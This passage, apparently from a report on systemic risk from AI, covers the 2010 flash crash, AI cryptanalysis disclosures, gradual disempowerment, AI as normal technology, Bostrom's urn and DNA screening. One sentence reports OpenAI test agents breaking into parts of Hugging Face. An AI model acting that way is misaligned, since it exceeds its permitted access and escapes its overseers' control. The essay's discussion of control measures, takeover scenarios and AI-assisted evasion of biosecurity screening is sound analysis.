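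An investment firm then started selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. The firm's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size, which used people as well as programs that took account of price, had taken the firm more than five hours.

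The rule worked badly because high volume does not always mean many buyers. Traders who buy a contract and resell it seconds later add to the volume without intending to keep the contract. If each contract the firm sold changed hands about 11 times in a minute, that volume alone would keep the program selling at the same pace, since 9% of 11 is about 1. More reselling would make the program sell faster.

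| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program started selling. The buyers included high-frequency traders, whose own programs hold contracts only briefly. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders began selling what they had bought, and the E-Mini fell 3%. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought futures and sold shares, so shares fell too. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to $58 million. |
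| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price steadied and then began to recover. |
| About 2:51 | The program finished selling. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares were back near their earlier prices. |

A separate crisis in individual shares continued after the E-Mini began to recover. Many firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check for errors. This was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some shares then sold for as little as one cent, matched with placeholder bids that dealers had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The Dow ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's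 *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The crash fits Perrow's theory well. The selling rule, the reselling and the safety pauses were each understandable, but they interacted in a way nobody had planned, faster than people could follow. The five-second halt briefly loosened the coupling.

### The dispute over causes

The exchange, CME, objected that the firm's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) also thought there was no single culprit. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, and concluded that these traders had made the crash worse but had not started it.

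In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Such orders can push prices down by making it seem that many people want to sell. At times, his orders made up 20% to 29% of all the E-Mini sell orders on the exchange's books. He pleaded guilty in 2016. But his program had stopped shortly before the steepest fall. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) considered it very unlikely that he had caused the crash.

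Regulators took almost five months to explain about half an hour of trading, even with detailed records, and researchers were still debating the explanation years later. The trading programs in 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written. A crash involving AI models might be harder to explain, because developers may not know why a model placed a particular order.

### AI traders and trading halts

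The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025) warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms using similar AI models or data could take similar positions and then sell at the same time. A model might also learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. In 2025, the committee and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, were also concerned about financial firms relying on a few AI suppliers. The International Monetary Fund had suggested in 2024 that regulators adapt trading halts to faster, AI-driven markets.

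An experiment at the US Federal Reserve gives some reason to worry less about herding. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had language models act as traders in a classic laboratory study. Each trader receives a private hint about what an asset is worth and sees what earlier traders did. People sometimes ignore their own hint and follow the crowd, but the models mostly relied on the hint. When Hansen and Lee told them to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd more in situations where following it made sense.

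The study tested whether models copy other traders, but not whether they independently make the same decisions. In a real market, a thousand copies of one model could all sell in response to the same news without any of them copying another. Differences in their instructions and data might reduce this effect, but the experiment was not designed to measure whether they do.

Trading halts have improved since 2010. American exchanges now pause individual shares after sharp moves, and stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though prices still fell a long way because the bad news was real.

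Trading halts can also cause trouble, as Perrow's theory suggests. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges halted trading in 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times, which made it hard to value funds that held the halted shares. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators dropped the rule after four trading days.

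AI may also help supervisors. *Predicting Financial Market Stress with Machine Learning* (Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues, 2025) forecast severe stress better than standard methods, especially three to twelve months ahead. Such a forecast gives supervisors time to ask banks to hold more reserves, but a crash that lasts minutes still needs an automatic response.

### Why so many systems share a few cryptographic methods

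If many banks relied on one AI model, a single fault could affect all of them, even if they traded slowly. Cryptography already creates this kind of dependence on a much larger scale. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists bank logins, calls, Wi-Fi, cars and electrical grids among the things cryptography protects.

Public-key cryptography lets a phone and a bank's computer agree on a secret key even if somebody is listening to the whole exchange. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which let the phone check that a software update came from its maker. Because nobody has proved that the calculations are hard to reverse, Pimpale suggested in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026) that AI might break these methods.

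Systems share cryptographic methods for good reasons. Both ends of a connection must use the same method, and people come to trust a method when experts have tried for years to break it and failed. There are too few experts to do this for thousands of methods.

Suppose 1,000 companies each used a different method with a 1% chance of a serious flaw. About 10 of them would have a flawed method. If they all shared one method with the same 1% chance, the expected number would still be 10, but there would be a 99% chance that none had a flawed method and a 1% chance that all 1,000 did. If closer scrutiny then reduced the risk to 0.1%, the expected number would fall to one, but all 1,000 could still fail together. When coding agents rewrite existing functions instead of sharing them, they increase the expected number of flaws but reduce the risk that one flaw affects every system at once.

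### The findings of December 2026

On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Eight large technology companies supported the advice.

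Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

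These findings are separate from research that Anthropic published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. The company is quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) as saying that those results have no practical consequences for today's systems but reduce long-term confidence in one type of lattice.

Accounts differ on what the NSA asked the companies to do. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the government had asked them to pause this research, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. It also reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused, and that new rules might require security clearances and give the NSA a first look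 at findings. On December 8, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but not slower research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have openly tried to break it for decades, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that, because two companies found weaknesses independently and others probably could too.

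A pause still has the advantage of leaving less for spies to steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might take the companies' work and build on it. The time gained is useful only if people spend it replacing the vulnerable methods, and secrecy makes that harder to organise. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST, the US standards agency, has not named the affected methods. Without that information, operators may replace the wrong systems first or rush the work and cause failures.

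### Breaking one link out of twenty

Jones warns that the weak links that limit how much AI can add to growth may also make its risks arrive sooner. The economy gains little until most links improve, but an attacker may need to break only one. Jones gives the examples of a powerful AI helping somebody hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Suppose an economy depends on 20 equally important links, such as electricity, payments and transport. The table applies Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula to this economy, using their elasticity of substitution of 0.3.

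| Change | Output, compared with 1 at the start |
|---|---|
| 17 links become ten times as productive | 2.23 |
| 17 links become infinitely productive | 2.25 |
| One link falls to half its normal level | 0.92 |
| One link falls to a tenth | 0.35 |
| One link stops completely | 0 |
| 17 links become ten times as productive, and one of the other three falls to a tenth | 0.36 |

In the last row, a failure in one link more than cancels an enormous improvement in 17 others. The improvement would also take much longer than the failure. An AI system that was exceptionally good only at finding software flaws would do little to improve the other links, but it could be enough for an attacker to make one link fail.

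Strengthening links protects better against accidents than against attacks. If each of the 20 links had a 1% chance of failing by accident in a given year, the chance that all of them held would be 82%. Making 17 of them perfect would raise this to 97%, but an attacker would choose one of the other three.

### Backups and faster repair

Many systems have backups, so they keep working when one part fails. If a part and its backup each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in only 0.01% of cases. But one cause can disable both. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, quotes Jones's main illustration of a weak link, the rubber O-ring seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger after cold weather made them brittle. The joint that leaked had a second O-ring as a backup, but the cold affected both. In the earlier example, if a shared cause disabled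 both parts in 0.2% of cases, the backup would reduce the risk from 1% to about 0.2%, not to 0.01%.

Cryptographers can build in a backup by combining an old method with a post-quantum one, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. Many web connections already do this. This combination should help with the flaws found in 2026, since the post-quantum standards do not share them, but AI might later find a separate flaw in the newer method. Backups are harder to provide for some physical links. Jones gives the example of the chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which no other firm could quickly replace.

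Fast repair weakens the argument further, because the losses in the table last only until somebody fixes the link. If 17 improved links raised output to 2.23 times its old level, the economy would have to stop completely for more than half the year to lose the whole gain. If each repair took a week, that would require about 29 complete stoppages a year. The flash crash did little lasting economic damage partly because most prices recovered within half an hour. AI could speed up repairs too, as the 11-day translation of Bun suggests.

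Some damage is permanent, however. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can decrypt it, and new encryption cannot protect messages they have already copied. Similarly, if a payment system fails and a hospital cannot buy supplies, patients could die before the system is repaired.

Replacing cryptography is also slow. Some devices have a cryptographic method built into their hardware, so their owners may have to replace the whole device. An executive order from June 2026 gives American government agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems to new methods, and until 2035 to finish. The NSA wants new equipment to have spare memory and processing power so that owners can change methods again. This should make future repairs faster, though engineers will have more options to test.

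The weaknesses became known at a fairly good time. In a July post by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out that AI was becoming good at breaking codes just as the world was replacing its main public-key methods. NIST had finished its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. If the December announcement had come three years earlier, operators would have had no finished standard to move to.

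## Whether AI is a further layer of the economy or a break with it

Long before computers, people depended on systems that nobody fully controlled, such as markets, large firms and government departments. Some writers see AI as the latest of these and expect societies to adapt to it as they adapted to electricity. Others expect a break with the past, because the earlier systems needed people to run them and AI might not. So far AI has changed most of the economy slowly, but people could lose their influence even through slow change if it removed the need for their work and judgement.

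### Theories of autonomous technology

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in 1954, in a book translated as *The Technological Society*, that technology develops by its own logic. He used "technique" for any method that people adopt because it is efficient, such as machines, filing systems and advertising. If one factory adopts a faster method, its competitors have to follow or close, so nobody really chooses. Ellul also thought that progress speeds up because techniques combine with each other.

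Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, made the more modest claim in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that people often adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. He called this reverse adaptation. For example, a school that buys a machine to mark multiple-choice tests may start teaching only what the machine can mark.

Ellul's theory predicts that societies will not give up an efficient method for moral or political reasons. Germany came close to doing so in 2023, when it closed its last three working nuclear reactors. A defender of Ellul could say that the technology was never abandoned, because other countries went on building reactors. But if any use anywhere counts as support, the theory is very hard to disprove. A better test would be whether nearly every country has given up a profitable technology for decades. Winner's claim is easier to accept because it predicts less.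 It would be wrong if people usually abandoned tools that did not serve their original goals.

The geologist Peter Haff treated all this as one physical system, the technosphere, made up of the world's large-scale technologies and the people and institutions that run them. In 2014, he proposed six rules for how people relate to it. One is that most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere going. Another is that the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can survive and do that work. In a conversation with the philosopher Erich Hörl, published by the Berlin arts centre HKW, Haff said that the technosphere depends completely on people but that "we are in its grip".

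A city, for example, stops working if its drivers and engineers stay at home, but its residents can't give up lorries and power stations either, because their food would soon run out. Haff's theory therefore predicts that people won't be able to shrink the technosphere much by choice. A large, deliberate and lasting fall in world energy use that left people healthy would be evidence against the theory.

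*Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk* (Ribeiro Mendes, 2021) asks whether keeping the technosphere going could endanger the human species. Haff's rules give some reason to worry, because if AI and robots replaced human drivers and engineers, the technosphere would no longer depend on keeping people alive.

### Arthur's second economy

Arthur described a digital layer of the economy in *The second economy* (McKinsey Quarterly, 2011). Airline passengers used to hand a paper ticket to a clerk. By 2011 they put a card into a machine, and within three or four seconds computers had checked the flight, the seat, the security records and any connections. Arthur called the network of such processes a second economy, and considered it autonomous because people may design it but are not directly involved in running it.

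Arthur predicted that it would be as large as the physical economy in about two decades, and that many office jobs would disappear for good. The main economic problem would then be sharing wealth rather than producing it. His later essay, *The Autonomous Economy*, placed this in a series of changes that began with cheap computing in the 1970s and 1980s and continued with connected computers in the 1990s and 2000s. By 2017, he argued, intelligence had moved out of workers' brains and into exchanges between algorithms.

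The prediction about size is hard to test because computing's small share of GDP is a poor measure of how much depends on it. Many payments, deliveries and flights would stop without computers.

Arthur's prediction about jobs has held up poorly so far. He linked the high unemployment after the 2008–09 recession to digital automation. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* recounts that the journalist Derek Thompson later found American unemployment below 5%, with employment and wages rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. If the share of people with jobs fell and stayed down while output kept growing, that would support Arthur's prediction.

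### Corporations as superintelligent agents

DeLong's *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems because they process information and coordinate millions of people through rules. *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) similarly treats the fear of a singularity caused by language models as a new version of old worries.

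Some people go further and compare corporations with superintelligent agents, since a large company can do things no individual could and may pursue profit at other people's expense. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2021 paper by Leggett that calls corporations "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Leggett argued that where the law is weak, a company can have a legal duty to harm people if that benefits its shareholders.

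If the comparison holds, we would expect companies to hide or ignore harm whenever that is profitable, and only outside pressure to stop them. Tobacco companies behaved like this for decades, but they depended on people who could object. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, secretly copied thousands of pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and the documents reached the press in 1994.

A group of people is also not superintelligent just because it is large. In 1999, more than 50,000 people voted on moves in a chess game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and lost. A company staffed by AI systems might be less limited, because it could have better thinkers than any human company and no employees who would talk to a journalist.

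In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare language models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies, because a model connects its user with the people who wrote the text it learned from. They reject the idea that AI models are developing into agents. They think the real singularity began with the Industrial Revolution and that AI is another stage of it, with messy effects that will depend heavily on existing institutions.

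The comparison with a library fits a document-summarising model better than a coding agent, which works alone for long periods and has learned partly by trial and error. If such agents could run a whole business without people, the comparison would be of little use.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a detailed case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed a great deal. They argue that new AI abilities affect society only after several slow steps. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, illustrates the steps with software:

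| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Researchers develop a new ability | Language models |
| Companies build products | A code editor that uses AI |
| Individuals learn to use them | People make simple apps with AI |
| Organisations and society adapt | Software tailored to each person |

A better model does little to speed up the last step, which may require new laws or new ways of organising work. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the delay in upgrading is very costly. They don't think self-improving AI would change this, because most of the obstacles lie outside the AI.

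They also think people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals. Limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs restrict what a system can do, whatever its goals. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says this kind of control doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are fairly easy to test. If either proved wrong, people would have less reason to think they could keep up with AI in other tasks that require judgement. Rapid job losses across many industries would count against the paper's account of how AI spreads through the economy.

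The evidence since 2025 is mixed. The labour market has changed slowly, as they expected. But the guide also described AI researchers as nowhere close to building self-improving systems. By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). AI companies may be a special case, because they know the tools best and do little physical work.

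AI has also proved harder to control than the guide suggested. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In their reply to Thompson, they accept that slow diffusion does not protect against attackers, who can use a new tool without reorganising a company. But they think restricting access to dangerous AI would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones. Controls on nuclear weapons are more practical because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

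They point out that software defenders have adapted to a similar change before. For years, programs have been better than unaided people at finding security flaws. Although anyone could use these programs, defenders gained more than attackers because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing.

*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes a current example. In what some people called "Black October", AI systems found serious flaws in core internet software, and the discoverers disclosed the flaws so that others could strengthen their systems. Schools, hospitals and small government offices often lack the staff to do this. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate over a long time, and that the American government is not good at this.

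*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI could have gradual effects without resembling earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues describe how gradual change driven by AI could end very differently from earlier gradual changes.

### Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned if it broadly gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps:

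1. The economy, culture and the state are fairly well aligned with people, but not automatically. People can reliably buy coffee, for example, because many others earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need their work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.
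3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence. A strike has little force when the employer does not need the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend.
4. Some incentives already reward harm, and AI could follow them more effectively. For instance, it could make addictive media more addictive.
5. Each system affects the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.
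6. If the losses add up, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to secure food.

This can happen even if no AI system seeks power, because managers and officials only have to follow their immediate interests while competitors overtake those who hold back.

The argument about states has some historical support. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them. Rulers also need soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could provide a state with both revenue and security without the cooperation of most of its citizens.

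The argument about culture is similar but more speculative. Until now, a belief that destroyed the people who held it usually died out with them. If AI systems could also spread beliefs among themselves, a harmful one could survive without human believers.

People could become richer while losing influence. Suppose output grows tenfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 20%, with AI-run companies controlling the rest. People could then buy twice as much overall. But if people and AI-run companies spent the same proportion of their budgets on land, people would get only a fifth of the land. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if people could no longer afford necessities.

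### Objections and replies

People might keep their votes and use them to tax AI companies and share the income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens who lived on government payments would depend on the state, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Owning shares might not protect people for long either. English landowners started the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost influence to entrepreneurs.

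Norway's experience is somewhat encouraging. The country was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one, so good institutions can survive a large income that does not come from taxing workers. But the Norwegian state still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and there is no example yet of a state that needs its citizens for almost nothing.

AI systems that faithfully served their users might also protect people's interests, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to do this. But they don't think obedient AI is enough. If every company's AI followed instructions to cut costs, the systems would together put millions of people out of work, even though each was doing its job.

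Another objection is that technology may not keep advancing while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds the assumption that it will in several gradual scenarios. But mass unemployment could reduce demand, cause unrest or bring a new government to power, and any of these could interrupt AI development. Interruptions would give people time to respond, but would help less if some countries kept developing AI.

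Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued to a Harvard audience that if believers in human decline had known five or ten years ago what today's AI could do, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is good evidence against a rapid decline, but Kulveit and colleagues give no dates for the decline they describe.

The theory is hard to test because it gives no dates, so the paper proposes several measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. The argument would look much weaker if AI could do most jobs and labour still received about 60% of GDP. It would also look weaker if a state that got most of its revenue from AI profits continued to respond to its citizens for decades.

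Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and speeding up democratic processes. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because countries that ignored them might grow richer. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Tainter and the cost of complexity

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter offers another reason to ask how long societies can keep adding layers. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, specialists and rules. The first additions bring large benefits and later ones bring less, but people have to pay for all of them. The later Roman Empire enlarged its army and bureaucracy to deal with invasions, and paid for them by raising taxes and putting less silver in its coins.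 In Tainter's view, the empire spent more and more just to keep what it had, which left it with few reserves for the next crisis.

A made-up example shows how AI might change this. Suppose the benefit of complexity is 20 times its square root, and each unit of complexity requires 1 in upkeep. A society gains most by stopping at 100 units, because any further unit would add less benefit than its upkeep. AI then halves the upkeep of each unit.

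| Situation | Complexity | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| AI halves the cost | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| People add complexity until more no longer pays | 400 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| AI becomes unavailable | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

AI makes this society better off, but people respond by building a system they could barely afford without it. At 400 units, adding more complexity is again not worthwhile, so a single improvement in AI only postpones Tainter's problem. Continued improvements could keep postponing it, because each halving of the cost doubles the net gain in this example. Cheap coal and oil have similarly made the complexity of modern societies easier to pay for.

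People could also use AI to simplify. Tainter's main example of an escape is the Byzantine Empire in the seventh century, which survived the loss of its richest provinces by greatly simplifying its army and administration. AI might make such changes less painful, for instance by finding overlapping regulations and predicting the effects of repealing them. But officials would still have to agree to give up their rules and departments.

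Tainter's theory is difficult to test because there is no common unit for measuring a society's complexity. It also doesn't settle whether AI is a new layer of the economy or a break with it, since in either case people could end up with a system they cannot do without.

### The November 2026 dispute over delegating decisions

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, transfer authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this transfer to the adoption of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

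Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

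Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

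Amodei's distinction is reasonable for a single task, but it may not hold when people delegate thousands. A government could let AI process tax returns, then decide appeals, then draft new tax laws. Ministers would approve every law, so AI would not formally govern anyone. After 20 years, though, perhaps nobody in the ministry could judge a draft or do the work without AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears an outcome like this, in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science.

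Amodei accepts part of this concern. He thinks companies may need to slow or stop automation that severely disrupts jobs, or that lets AI build its successors without enough supervision. The companies therefore disagree less about principles than their public statements suggest. Kulveit and colleagues would question whether any one company could hold back while its competitors went ahead.

### Running and extending the economy without people

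Earlier layers of the economy needed human labour and judgement both to run and to grow:

| Layer | What keeps it running | What extends it |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Buyers and sellers | Merchants, investors and inventors |
| Bureaucracies and corporations | Officials, managers and workers | Lawmakers and executives |
| Arthur's second economy | Mostly software, with people for repairs and physical work | Programmers and engineers |
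| AI agents in 2026 | Mostly software, with people setting goals and checking results | People and, increasingly, AI |

The software in Arthur's second economy, such as check-in systems, could already run for long periods with little human help, but people still had to write its replacements. Coding agents now do much of that work, so AI is starting to remove the need for people in both running software and writing it.

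For now, AI is best described as a further layer of the economy, though it relies on people less than any earlier layer did. Agents working alone still do badly at open-ended research, and people still build the chip factories and power stations that AI depends on.

AI would be a break with the existing economy if companies made up of AI systems could earn money, maintain their equipment and build better successors without employing anyone. Ball expects people to stay in charge, but The Harvard Crimson reports that he accepts he could be wrong. He said that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many of the basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

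## Whether faster technology raises or lowers total risk

Faster technological progress can reduce the total risk of catastrophe, because people spend less time exposed to each danger before a safeguard arrives. It can also greatly increase the risk if it speeds up dangerous inventions but not safeguards. Economic models support both conclusions, depending largely on what they assume about safeguards. This assumption matters a great deal for AI because AI speeds up some kinds of work much more than others.

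### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot uninvent a technology. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. This is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a civilisation destroyed by a black ball would not be around to look back on it.

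Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Governments could not have kept such a simple method secret for long or removed the materials from circulation, and a few people among millions would have used the weapon.

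The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. Devastation here means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He describes four kinds of danger:

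| Kind of danger | Example |
|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| Powerful states gain by striking first | An easy way to track submarines that carry nuclear missiles |
| Many small actions add up to a disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

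### How recombination changes the urn

In the simplest version of Bostrom's urn, every colour is a surprise and no ball affects another. He suggests that the balls could instead have textures that hint at their colour, and that strings could join related balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. He also says that a period of danger can end when people develop affordable protection, although there may never be any against nuclear weapons.

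Each new technology can be combined with existing ones to make more technologies. Suppose one in 1,000 pairs of technologies is dangerous. A stock of 100 technologies then has about 5 dangerous pairs among its 4,950, and a stock of 200 has about 20 among its 19,900. Doubling the stock roughly quadruples the number of dangerous pairs. But it could also quadruple the number of protective ones, so the effect on total risk depends on which combinations people find and use first.

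If many dangerous combinations need the same ingredient, people can prevent them all by controlling that ingredient. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because bomb material is hard to make. Bostrom suggests a similar control for biology, with a few closely monitored companies making DNA to order instead of every laboratory buying its own machine.

### Screening orders for DNA

Scientists who design a protein on a computer often order the DNA that encodes it from specialised companies. These companies use software to compare orders with the sequences of known toxins and dangerous microbes. AI tools that design proteins weakened this check because they can propose a protein that may work like a known one but has a different sequence.

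Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used freely available AI tools to test the screening software. The software missed thousands of altered designs. Jacob Beal, a co-author whose team makes one of the screening programs, told The Tech (2025) that his team's program had caught almost none of 10,000 altered versions of one toxin.

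The researchers then worked with four DNA companies to repair the software. Donlon, writing for the engineering site GlobalSpec, reports that the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The designs were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many of the proteins would work. The study therefore showed a gap in the screening, but not that somebody could have used it to make a weapon.

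The repair is an example of a safeguard catching up with an invention, but it is incomplete. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was glad that researchers had recognised the problem early, but expected it to be much harder to predict dangerous proteins that do not yet exist. Screening by DNA companies also misses laboratories that make their own DNA. Another co-author, James Diggans, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that the American government had encouraged manufacturers of DNA-making machines to screen their customers too. A second check like this helps most if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first.

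### State risk and transition risk

State risk is danger that accumulates the longer people stay in a vulnerable condition. During the Cold War, for example, the two sides had up to 70,000 nuclear warheads, and each year brought another chance of war. The gap in DNA screening was also a state risk, because attackers could exploit it until somebody closed it.

Transition risk is a danger people face once, when a technology arrives. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations correctly ruled this out, but such calculations can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15.

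If the Cold War had ended ten years sooner, the world would have avoided ten years of state risk. Delaying the first nuclear test, in 1945, by ten years would not have changed whether the atmosphere could ignite, but it would have given physicists more time to check their calculations.

### Why speed can lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study catastrophes that would cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss. In their basic model, the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, A:

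chance of survival = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

X is the sum of the risk at every level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, which halves X. For example, if a dangerous period lasts 100 years with a risk of 0.5% a year, X is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61%. If people get through the same stages in 50 years, X is 0.25 and the chance is 78%.

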